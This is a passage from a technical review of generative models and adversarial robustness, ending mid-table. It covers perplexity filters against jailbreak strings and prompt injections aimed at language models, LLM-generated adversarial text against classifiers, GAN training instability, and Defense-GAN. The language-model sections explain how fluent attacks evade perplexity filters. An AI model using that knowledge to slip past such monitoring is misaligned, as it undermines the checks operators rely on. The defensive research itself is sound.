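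The label problem that Fetaya and colleagues described persists in this model. Plain likelihood training gave 83.3% accuracy, and further training that penalised high likelihood under wrong labels raised this to 88.7%. The codes are also unstable. In one example, adding slight noise to an image's features changed 69% of its codes, and with them the likelihood, even though the picture looked the same. The classifier averages over several noisy copies to reduce this effect, but an attacker could choose the perturbation instead of drawing it at random.

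Its robustness results include ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that other classifiers got wrong. Accuracy on these photographs is 10.0% for the autoregressive classifier, 16.2% for the diffusion classifier, 2.0% for ResNet-50 and 21.7% for the best discriminative model in the comparison. These figures measure performance on difficult photographs, not robust accuracy, because nobody optimised the images against the model being tested.

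Other recent work uses diffusion models without classifying by Bayes' rule. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on a diffusion model's internal features. One of them kept 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which is lower than methods that train explicitly for robustness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) improves adversarial training by using diffusion models to supply both synthetic images and internal representations for the classifier to match. The trained classifier runs without the diffusion model, so it needs no extra computation per image.

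## Language models that score and write adversarial text

A language model is an autoregressive model of text that works on tokens (words or parts of words) instead of colour values. It can score a suspicious text, much as PixelDefend scores an image, and it can also write adversarial text. A reader can see any change to a text, so attacks can't rely on faint perturbations. Instead, they either add something odd, which a language model may detect, or reword the input so that it still reads naturally.

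### Perplexity and the filter

The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The cat sat down" the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Their product is 0.0025, and the perplexity is 0.0025^(−1/4), or about 4.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens. Replacing "down" with a bizarre token that has a probability of 0.00005 raises the perplexity to about 45.

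A perplexity filter rejects any input whose perplexity is above a threshold. A short stretch of nonsense can go undetected because perplexity is averaged over the whole input. If 180 ordinary tokens have a loss of 3 nats each and 20 nonsense tokens have a loss of 9, the overall perplexity is about 37, compared with 20 for the ordinary tokens. Many filters therefore score short windows of text and use the highest result. A window inside the nonsense would have a perplexity of about 8,100. However, one odd phrase in a harmless text can then trigger the filter.

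A defender can set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a reference collection, or choose an acceptable false-positive rate and find the score that gives that rate on harmless texts. Either way, the threshold is suitable only for inputs that resemble the texts used to set it.

### First tests on nonsense strings

In 2023, researchers showed that an optimisation program could find nonsense strings that made chat models answer requests they would normally refuse. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested perplexity filters on such strings with five language models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded requests. At most 1% of the inputs with nonsense strings passed a filter that scored the whole input, and none of those tested passed a filter that scored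 windows of ten tokens.

However, the whole-input filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions from another collection, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. With one model, the windowed filter flagged 16%. The threshold had been set to produce no alarms on one collection, so these false alarms show how poorly a threshold can transfer to another. Jain and colleagues judged it untenable to drop about one ordinary request in ten, and suggested passing flagged inputs to other defences instead.

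Jain and colleagues also let the attacker's optimiser take perplexity into account. Uesato and colleagues had defeated an image detector this way, but the text optimisers of 2023 mostly failed to find strings that were both fluent and effective. Text is harder to search than images because a token can't change by a small amount. Jain and colleagues left open whether better optimisers would succeed.

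In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 machine-made attacks. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, but many of these were very short, while the attacks were long because they added a string to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length.

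They measured performance with F2, a score from 0 to 100% that combines the detection rate with precision (the share of alarms that are right) and gives more weight to detection. The best single threshold scored 87.2% and the two-feature classifier 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, although it had trained on attacks from the same program. Its scores imply at most a couple of false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. It missed all 23 attacks written by people, whose perplexity was similar to that of normal text.

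### Fluent attacks

A perplexity filter measures only how predictable text is, so it misses fluent adversarial text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a filter on emails containing hidden instructions for Google's Gemini models. With thresholds that flagged at most 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught 68% to 90% of nonsense attacks but did poorly on readable ones.

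Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) ran a harder test in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. They collected 1,012 attacks from five programs, most of which aim for natural-looking text, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexities of the fluent attacks. Whole-input perplexity had an area under the ROC curve of 0.46 to 0.51 across six models, which is close to chance and almost inevitable given the matching. The best windowed filters reached F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.83, where F1 weights precision and detection rate equally.

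Those scores are less impressive than they look, because a filter that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 when half of the inputs are adversarial. For one of the models, LLaMA-2-7B, the published figures for the best window size imply that the filter caught roughly 83% of attacks but also flagged about 42% of harmless prompts.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose a detector that adds up small deviations over the length of the input. At each position it measures the entropy of the next-token prediction, which is high when the model is unsure what comes next. It compares this with the level typical of the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of every conversation. If Z_t is the standardised difference at position t, the detector keeps a running total

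W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t)

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. One surprising word has little lasting effect, but a long run of slightly raised uncertainty keeps adding to the total. On LLaMA-2-7B this gave an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best window. A running total of ordinary negative log-likelihoods did even better, at 0.87, so the improvement comes mainly from the adding up. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the detector.

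Fluent adversarial text can have lower perplexity than real text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied adversarial documents planted among those that a language model looks up before answering. On one set of general questions, clean documents had an average perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while adversarial ones clustered around 12.2. The area under the ROC curve was 0.548, close to chance. On financial questions it was 0.197, which means that adversarial documents usually had lower perplexity than clean ones. Similarly, generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Rejecting low-perplexity documents instead would not help, because it would also reject the most fluent legitimate ones.

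### Ordinary text with high perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity for program code, mathematical expressions, languages other than English, misspellings and very short messages. Their calculation could not define a perplexity for one-word replies such as "yes" or "thanks", because these contain no earlier token to predict from.

Typing errors can have a surprisingly large effect. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives these GPT-2 perplexities:

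| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

Adding one letter to the sentence raises its perplexity above 997, the best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found. Reversing the sentence's meaning changes its perplexity far less.

The choice of scoring model matters for languages other than English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, found that GPT-2 gave weaker and less stable probability estimates outside English. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) links higher perplexity to several languages with small text collections. A single perplexity threshold for all languages would therefore tend to reject more harmless messages from speakers of rare languages.

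Perplexity filters don't always mistake code and mathematics for adversarial text. *SelfGrader* (2026) measured a false-positive rate of 0.00 for one such filter on both school mathematics problems and programming tasks. These are tidy benchmark prompts, and pasted error logs or half-finished formulas may be harder to predict, but the result shows that the false-positive rate depends heavily on the threshold and the test data.

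### Base rates

As with image detectors, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a filter that detects 95% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless inputs is right in only 1.9% of its alarms. In general,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of adversarial inputs, r the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Raising detection to 100% would bring precision only to 2.0%. To make half of the alarms right, the defender would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1%.

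The filters in the tests would do no better at this base rate. Even with perfect detection, the 6.3% false-positive rate that Jain and colleagues measured would mean that only 1.6% of alarms were correct. For the windowed filter on Alshaalan and Rodrigues's matched prompts, the figure would be about 0.2%. Their harmless prompts are unusually difficult, so a real service might see fewer false alarms. Few tests on balanced data reveal the problem.

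Alshaalan and Rodrigues also built a more realistic stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were adversarial. At that share, only 45% of alarms would be correct from the filter that catches 95% of adversarial prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. They chose 4.2% because toxic and unsafe inputs make up about 3% to 10% of real logs. Those counts include every kind of unsafe request, so machine-optimised attacks are probably much rarer.

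A low-compute filter is more useful when it only selects prompts for a closer check. In the same stream, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their detector to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text. This avoided 42% of the calls to LLaMA Guard and kept F1 at 0.82, compared with 0.81 when LLaMA Guard checked every prompt. A windowed perplexity filter in the same role avoided 18%.

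### Language models as writers

Language models now write adversarial examples to test the robustness of text classifiers. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. A language model rewrote texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and a further check compared the meaning of each rewrite with that of the original. The rewriting model could try again up to eight times, using feedback from the classifier and the check.

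Of the two versions, the table covers the one that was stronger overall. It lists that version's attack success rate and the share of its rewrites that a whole-input perplexity filter missed at a 1% false-positive rate. The two spam rows use different datasets.

| Task | Success against GPT-4o | Missed by filter | Success against Llama-3-70B | Missed by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 100% | 63.5% | 98.4% |
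| Other spam | 47.4% | 97.8% | 61.3% | 91.2% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 95.6% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 97.3% | 86.0% | 98.9% |
| False news | 65.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Perplexity barely helped to detect the rewrites, since a filter that flagged 1% of texts at random would miss 99% of them. An older attack based on typing errors, synonyms and unguided paraphrases succeeded at most 1.2% of the time against the same classifiers. The new rewrites that fooled one classifier also fooled a different one in 68% to 100% of cases.

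Sultana and colleagues also tried paraphrasing each input before classification, the text equivalent of purification. This stopped 16% to 25% of the spam rewrites that had previously succeeded, but at most 10% of the other successful rewrites. For hateful and toxic text, the paraphrasing model tended to soften the wording, which removed the evidence the classifier needed.

### Whether the label survives

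These success rates measure errors only if the original label is still correct for the rewritten text. With images, a small perturbation budget makes this a fairly safe assumption. With text, changing a single word can change the meaning, and perplexity can't detect that change, as the film example shows.

Sultana and colleagues used Llama-3-70B to score how similar rewrites were to the original texts, but on inspection they found that it gave high scores to some rewrites that contained only fragments of the original. Hateful comments often became less aggressive, and spam lost its links and telephone numbers. Some false news reports gained invented scenarios and still passed the check. If a rewrite makes a hateful comment harmless, a classifier that labels it harmless is correct, so the attack has failed.

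This matters most for the highest figures in the table. If a quarter of the successful hate-speech rewrites against GPT-4o were no longer hateful, the true success rate would be about 73% instead of 97%. Classifiers also mistake harmless text for toxic text. A separate toxicity classifier gave a score of 0.966 to a sentence advising people not to use an insult, apparently because it contained the insult.

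*LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether adversarial texts made by several methods had kept their meaning. Scores were 61–66% for film reviews and 76–82% for three of the methods on news. GPT-4o labelled only about 90% of the original texts correctly, so some of the apparent changes in meaning are probably its own mistakes. Language models are also doubtful judges of adversarial text, which may mislead them as well as the classifier.

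Human judges avoid that problem. *Q-FAKER* (2025) asked four people to label adversarial texts written by a language model and to rate how natural they sounded and how well they preserved the original meaning. It concludes that the texts largely kept their meaning, though four judges is a small panel for labels as subjective as "toxic". *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) had three language models paraphrase statements to reverse a lie detector's verdict. Human raters then judged the unfiltered rewrites, since filtering would have hidden how often the models produce unusable text. Without human checks, a published success rate for rewritten text is best read as an upper bound.

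## Why generative adversarial networks are hard to train

In a GAN, an update that helps one of the two networks usually raises the other's loss, so neither loss has to fall as the images get better. PixelCNNs and language models train on a single loss, and a falling loss on new data means the model is improving. GAN training can fail because the generator gets no useful gradient, because the two networks never converge, or because the generator covers only part of the data.

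### Vanishing gradients

A generator learns only from gradients that pass through the discriminator. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why these tend to vanish. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator brings the GAN objective to

2 · JSD(p_data, p_G) − 2 log 2

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With m as the average of the two distributions, it is

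JSD(p_data, p_G) = ½ KL(p_data ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_G ‖ m)

and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The JSD is 0 when real and generated images have the same distribution. If the two distributions don't overlap, m is half of p_data wherever real images occur and half of p_G wherever generated ones do. Every logarithm in the formula then equals log 2, and so does the JSD, however near the distributions are to each other.

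Suppose every real data point is the number 0 and the generator always outputs θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is log 2 for every θ except 0, whether θ is 5 or 0.001. Its slope at those points is zero, so gradient descent can't move θ toward 0. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is |θ|, so following its slope downward moves θ toward 0. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives the same example with two parallel lines.

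Real GANs are probably close to this situation. A generator with 100 latent variables can only produce images on a surface of at most 100 dimensions within the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, and natural images also seem to lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Two such surfaces meet almost nowhere unless they align perfectly. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that, in this case, a perfect discriminator exists and is flat almost everywhere on both surfaces.

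They checked this with DCGAN, a convolutional GAN from 2015. After 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the data), they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in under 50 updates, even when the samples already looked remarkably good. In what they call the best case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator updates. When this happens in an ordinary training run, the discriminator's loss is near zero and the samples stop improving.

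"Generative Adversarial Nets", the paper that introduced GANs, had already noted the problem and proposed replacing the generator loss log(1 − D(G(z))) with −log D(G(z)). Most GANs since then have used this "non-saturating" loss. If D is a sigmoid of some score, the slope of the old loss with respect to that score has magnitude D, and the slope of the new one has magnitude 1 − D. For a generated image with D = 0.001, the magnitude rises from 0.001 to 0.999.

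However, the gradient must still pass from the score back to the image through the discriminator, which may be nearly flat around that image. Arjovsky and Bottou found that with the new loss, the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the samples clearly worse. They also prove that the updates have infinite variance if the discriminator's errors behave like independent noise, though they admit that this assumption is too strong. The survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) also reports that the non-saturating loss eases vanishing gradients but contributes to oscillation.

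### Cycling and divergence

Useful gradients don't guarantee that training settles. Take the game

min over x, max over y of x · y

whose solution is x = y = 0. If both sides take a gradient step of size h at the same time, the updates are

x ← x − h·y and y ← y + h·x

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the distance itself grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005, per step, and by a factor of about 145 over 1,000 steps. Smaller steps slow the divergence but don't stop it. With infinitely small steps, the path circles the solution forever.

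Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) show in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* that a very small GAN behaves the same way. All real data sit at 0, the generator outputs θ, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ. While θ is away from 0, the discriminator's slope grows and drives θ towards the data. The slope is largest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots and keeps going until the slope changes sign. The same process then repeats from the other side. When the two networks take turns updating instead of updating together, the parameters follow stable cycles around the solution.

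The loss doesn't push the discriminator's slope to zero once the generator matches the data. The same can happen with images if the data lie on a thin manifold, because the discriminator can then keep a slope that points off the manifold without increasing its loss. An earlier proof shows that GAN training converges from starting points near the solution when the data spread through the whole space, but Mescheder and colleagues point out that images probably don't satisfy its assumptions. In practice, cycling makes sample quality rise and fall between checkpoints, so the final model may be worse than an earlier one.

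### Mode collapse

In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained a small GAN on points from eight Gaussians arranged in a ring. The generator concentrated on one cluster at a time, moving around the ring but never spreading out over it.

For a fixed discriminator, the generator's loss is lowest when every output is the single point with the highest score, so each generator update is a small step towards collapse. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, another point scores highest, and the generator moves there, so this kind of collapse is a form of cycling. Metz and colleagues counter it by "unrolling" the discriminator, which means calculating how it would change over its next few updates and including that reaction in the generator's gradient. On test data arranged in a ring, the generator covered the whole ring with ten unrolled updates.

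They repeated the test on images that combine three MNIST digits, which gives 1,000 combinations to cover. With a discriminator half the generator's size, unrolling raised the number of combinations the generator produced from 628 to 817. With a quarter-size discriminator, the number rose from 31 to 327. Unrolling's extra updates add computation to every generator step.

Total collapse is easy to see because the samples all look alike, but missing modes are much harder to spot, since nobody can tell from 64 samples which of 1,000 kinds of image are absent. Dropping rare kinds can even make samples look better, because the generator can use more of its capacity for common ones. In a defence such as Defense-GAN, which rebuilds an image before classifying it, a missing mode leaves some legitimate images without a good reconstruction. A collapsed AdvGAN, a network trained to output adversarial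 perturbations, would give much the same perturbation for every image.

The non-saturating loss also makes missing modes cheap. With a perfect discriminator, Arjovsky and Bottou calculate that its gradient matches that of

KL(p_G ‖ p_data) − 2 · JSD(p_G, p_data)

If half of the real images are cats and half are dogs, and the generator produces perfect cats but no dogs, then KL(p_G ‖ p_data) is log 2. The reverse divergence, KL(p_data ‖ p_G), which maximum likelihood minimises, is infinite because the generator gives dogs zero probability. The minus sign in front of the JSD is also odd, since it rewards a difference between the distributions. The calculation assumes that both distributions have densities, which Arjovsky and Bottou elsewhere argue is unrealistic for GANs. It therefore explains the tendency to drop modes but doesn't prove that a real GAN will drop them.

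### Changing the loss or the discriminator

The least-squares GAN trains the discriminator to output 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones, while the generator minimises (D(G(z)) − 1)². The slope of this loss grows as D(G(z)) moves away from 1, so poorly rated images tend to give the generator a larger gradient than nearly convincing ones. This avoids the saturation of the logarithmic loss, but the generator still receives no gradient if the discriminator's output is constant around the generated images.

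Arjovsky and colleagues replace the JSD with the Wasserstein distance. Nobody can compute this distance directly for images, but an equivalent form is

max over D of E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

where D, now called a critic, may output any number but may not change faster than its input does (a 1-Lipschitz function). To keep the slope bounded, they clip every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, and they update the critic five times for each generator step. They call clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. If the bound is loose, the critic takes a long time to train, and if it is tight, gradients vanish in deep networks.

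*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) drops clipping in favour of a gradient penalty

λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

where the points x̂ lie on straight lines between real and generated images. The penalty pulls the slope towards 1 at those points, where the ideal critic has a slope of exactly 1. GAN researchers abbreviate the two versions to WGAN and WGAN-GP.

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and three co-authors proposed in 2018, changes the discriminator rather than the loss. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. No layer can then stretch the difference between two inputs, and the usual activation functions don't either, so the discriminator's output can't change by more than its input does.

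Arjovsky and colleagues claimed that mode collapse is impossible when the critic is trained to its optimum. In practice, the critic gets only a few updates before each generator update, and Mescheder and colleagues show that WGAN and WGAN-GP then generally do not converge in their one-parameter example. WGAN-GP's penalty pushes the critic's slope toward 1 even when the generator is already perfect, and this slope keeps moving the generator away from the solution. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice, but they do not explain why.

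Their own remedy is to penalise any slope at all:

R₁ = (γ/2) · E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over real images

R₂ = (γ/2) · E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over generated images

In the game with x and y, this amounts to subtracting (γ/2)·y² from the objective that y maximises. With γ = 1 and steps of 0.1, the distance from the solution now shrinks by about 4.6% per step on average, instead of growing by 0.5%. For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to a solution, the steps are small enough, and the generator can match the data exactly. The theorem does not cover early training, when the networks are far from any solution. In their image experiments, training without a penalty quickly collapsed, while R₁ alone was enough to train on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

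Adding Gaussian noise to real and generated images also works, because it makes the distributions overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou warn that if noise is added only when training the discriminator, the generator can exploit the discriminator's errors on noise-free generated images, which almost never appear in its training data. The generator would then learn to produce meaningless images that are adversarial examples against the discriminator.

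### Measuring samples without a likelihood

GANs don't provide a likelihood, so researchers can't score them on held-out images in bits per dimension. Their losses are also a poor measure of sample quality, since each network's loss depends on the current state of the other network, although the WGAN critic's loss does seem to track quality. Most comparisons rely on a separate classifier, usually Inception, a network trained on ImageNet.

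The Inception Score, from 2016, is high when the classifier is confident about each generated image and the predicted classes vary. A model that produces one perfect image per class gets the best possible score. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares generated and real images in an inner layer of the same network. It fits a Gaussian to each set of features, with means μ and covariances Σ, and computes

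FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

A lower FID is better. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A generator that makes only one image per class has too little spread, which raises its FID.

FID has several known faults:

- It compares only means and covariances, so two quite different sets of features can score as identical.
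- A program that returns stored training images gets an excellent score.
- It depends on the number of samples. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared real CIFAR-10 training images with real test images, 10,000 of each, and got 5.19 instead of 0. Published scores below 2 usually rest on 50,000 samples, so they don't mean that a GAN's images are more realistic than photographs.
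- It favours models that learned from the same data as Inception. Some GANs use an ImageNet classifier inside the discriminator, which lowers their FID without improving their results with human judges.

FID also mixes poor quality and poor variety into one number. Precision is the share of generated images that look like real data, and recall is the share of real data that the generator can produce. Lucic and colleagues measured both on drawings of triangles, where they could compute any image's distance to the nearest true triangle. To measure recall, they searched for the latent vector whose output came closest to each test image. For photographs, the usual method draws a sphere around each image's features, extending to one of its nearest neighbours, and treats the union of the spheres as the data manifold. An outlying image gets a large sphere, which can inflate the score.

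### The effect of the tuning budget

Lucic and colleagues used FID to test whether the new losses were better. They compared seven GANs on four datasets, using the same optimiser and the same or closely matched networks. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each GAN on each dataset, then retrained the GAN with the best setting 50 times from different random starts. Reproducing the study would take almost seven years on one graphics card. The table shows the mean FID over those repeated runs, excluding outliers, for the losses described above.

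| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

No loss is best on every dataset. WGAN-GP, for example, is the best on CelebA and the worst on MNIST. The least-squares result for CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 47.5, which makes the mean nearly meaningless. The main finding is that a "bad" GAN with many hyperparameter trials can beat a "good" one with few. When the search budget was small, the differences between GANs weren't statistically significant. A paper that compares only its best run with less-tuned baselines may therefore show nothing about its new loss.

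Lucic and colleagues go further in their abstract, saying they found no evidence that any GAN consistently beats the non-saturating one. That seems too strong, because WGAN has a lower mean FID on all four datasets. The gap is negligible on MNIST but almost 14 points on CelebA, where the standard deviations are 2.0 and 3.3. However, good settings for the non-saturating GAN on one dataset also worked on others, while WGAN needed more retuning. These results all come from one small architecture, and Lucic and colleagues note that the losses might differ more in larger networks.

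### R3GAN

By 2020 the best GANs, such as Nvidia's StyleGAN2, combined the non-saturating loss and R₁ with a long list of tricks. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argue that a better loss makes most of the tricks unnecessary. Their model, R3GAN, combines both zero-centred penalties with a relativistic loss:

min over G, max over D of E[−log(1 + exp(−(D(x) − D(G(z)))))]

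The discriminator's score for a generated image now matters only relative to its score for a real image x. Under the ordinary loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past a single boundary between real and generated data, even if they end up in the same place. Pairing each sample with a real image in effect puts a boundary near every real image. Earlier work had proved that this loss has no local minima that correspond to missing modes, but Huang and colleagues prove that without a penalty, gradient descent sometimes still fails to reach the good solution.

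They tested four combinations on the 1,000-combination digit task:

| Loss | Penalties | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 |
| Ordinary | R₁ and R₂ | 693 |
| Relativistic | R₁ only | Training diverged |
| Ordinary | R₁ only | Training diverged |

Training with R₁ has been proven to converge when it starts near a solution, but a new generator is far from one. Both runs that used R₁ as their only penalty broke down early, and varying its weight from 0.1 to 100 in the relativistic run didn't help. R₁ penalizes the discriminator's slope on real images and does little to control it on generated images, where the slope exploded. In these experiments, the penalties stabilize training, and the relativistic loss improves coverage.

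Huang and colleagues then removed ten features from StyleGAN2, including the style mechanism it is named after, and rebuilt it with newer network designs. On 256 × 256 pixel face photographs from the FFHQ dataset, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 7.52 after a short training run. Removing the features raised this to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, a residual network to 9.95, and wider blocks with grouped convolutions to 7.05. The network changes therefore account for about 85% of the improvement over the stripped version. They argue that the stable loss allows the newer network to train. The digit task supports this, because a small residual network diverged there unless training used both penalties, but their sequence of steps doesn't include the final network with the old loss.

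R3GAN reached these FID scores with full training. The second column gives the best earlier GAN in the comparison that doesn't use an ImageNet classifier for training; StyleGAN-XL does. The number in brackets is how many times the diffusion model runs its network per image.

| Dataset | R3GAN | Best earlier GAN | StyleGAN-XL | Best many-step diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 3.78 | 2.19 | 4.98 (200) |
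| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 1.85 | 2.48 (35) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 4.06 | 1.52 | 2.23 (79) |

StyleGAN-XL has a better (lower) FID than R3GAN on CIFAR-10 but covers less of the data, with a recall of 0.47 compared with 0.57. On ImageNet, diffusion models cover slightly more than R3GAN, with a recall of about 0.63 compared with 0.59. Huang and colleagues did not test ImageNet above 64 × 64 pixels. They also say R3GAN lacks features that make it easy to find the latent vector for a given image. A defence based on reconstruction would need to find that vector.

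### Is instability still the main obstacle?

Older GANs are still unstable to train. *EmbeddGAN* (2026) reports that the FID of a DCGAN trained on CelebA changed by up to 15 points from one epoch to the next. On MNIST, the same design's FID spiked at epoch 300 and took 25 epochs to recover. These scores use only 5,000 samples, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. On CIFAR-10, DCGAN still had the best FID of the models compared throughout training.

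The optimiser can matter more than the loss. *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (2026) trained a WGAN-GP with nine optimisers, and the mean FID ranged from 79 to 250. In *HVAdam* (2025), a plain WGAN trained with the paper's new optimiser had a better FID than a WGAN-GP trained with any of the other optimisers. Both papers promote an optimiser, but their results agree with the earlier finding that a gain from tuning can easily be mistaken for a gain from a new loss.

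Instability is probably no longer the main obstacle for anyone who can start from a recipe like R3GAN's. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), for example, uses R3GAN, chosen for its stability, to generate images of embryos. GANs also seem to scale better than their reputation suggests. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports that its largest model reached a low FID on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels within 60 epochs, while comparable single-pass generators took 250 or 480. A larger model does more computation in each epoch, so fewer epochs don't necessarily mean less computation.

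Poor coverage is harder to fix. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) examines a milder collapse, in which many latent vectors lead to nearly the same output. On data spread evenly around a ring, both an ordinary GAN and one with R₁ produced samples bunched on narrow arcs, and switching to the relativistic loss did not fix this. On a mixture of Gaussians, the paper's new penalty spread the samples within each cluster, but it left one cluster uncovered until it was combined with a gradient penalty. A GAN can thus train smoothly and reach every mode but still reproduce the variety within each mode poorly, and its FID may be good despite this failure.

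### One stable loss, but slow sampling

Autoregressive training has a fixed objective because, unlike GAN training, it doesn't involve a second, competing network. The learning rate still needs tuning, but a failed run is obvious from the loss. Held-out likelihood also reveals when a model has memorised its training data, whereas FID gives such a model a better score.

The maximum likelihood loss also pushes a model to cover all of the training data. If a model trained on cats and dogs gave dogs a probability near zero, the dogs in the training set would make its loss very large. The loss only weakly penalizes the opposite mistake, giving probability to unrealistic samples. Mixing a good model with noise barely changes its likelihood, whereas a GAN's discriminator would learn to reject the noise almost immediately.

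Autoregressive models are easy to train but slow to sample from. A pixel-by-pixel model needs at least 1,024 sequential predictions for a 32 × 32 image and 65,536 for a 256 × 256 image, while a GAN generator produces either in a single pass. This speed matters a great deal for a defence that must run its generator many times per input, or for an attacker who wants thousands of adversarial examples.

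## Defense-GAN, which rebuilds an image before classifying it

A GAN gives no likelihood, but a defender can still measure how closely its generator can reproduce a suspicious image. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) builds a defence on this idea. It replaces every incoming image with the nearest image the generator can produce, and the classifier receives only the replacement. The paper appeared at the same conference as PixelDefend. The 2018 re-test only partly defeated the defence.

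### Finding the nearest generated image

For an input x, the defence looks for the latent vector

z* = arg min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z*) to the classifier. No formula gives z*, so the defence searches for it:

1. Draw R random latent vectors.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent on the squared error.
3. Keep the result with the smallest error and classify the image it produces.
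4. If the system may reject inputs, flag the image when the remaining error exceeds a threshold.

Reconstructing an MNIST image takes about 0.7 seconds on one graphics card with 200 steps and 10 starts. The generator comes from a Wasserstein GAN trained only on clean images, so the defence doesn't depend on assumptions about the attack. The defender can train the classifier on the original images, on their reconstructions, or on both.

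The projection might remove a perturbation because the generator's images form a surface with at most as many dimensions as z. Suppose z has 100 dimensions and the surface is flat near the image. A perfect projection then keeps only the part of the perturbation that runs along the surface. For a random perturbation of a digit with 784 pixels, that part has on average 100/784, or 13%, of the squared length, so the projection shrinks the perturbation to about 36% of its length. However, an attacker can choose a perturbation that runs along the surface, which the projection leaves intact.

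Defense-GAN should leave clean images almost unchanged if its GAN is good enough. Samangouei and colleagues cite a proof that the expected distance from a real image to the nearest generated one goes to zero if the generator's distribution converges to that of the data. Real GANs often don't reach this convergence, as the previous section showed.

### Steps and restarts

The table shows how the search settings affect accuracy on MNIST. The attacked images come from a black-box fast gradient attack with a perturbation limit of 0.3, and the classifier was trained on reconstructions.

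| Steps L | Starts R | No attack | Attacked |
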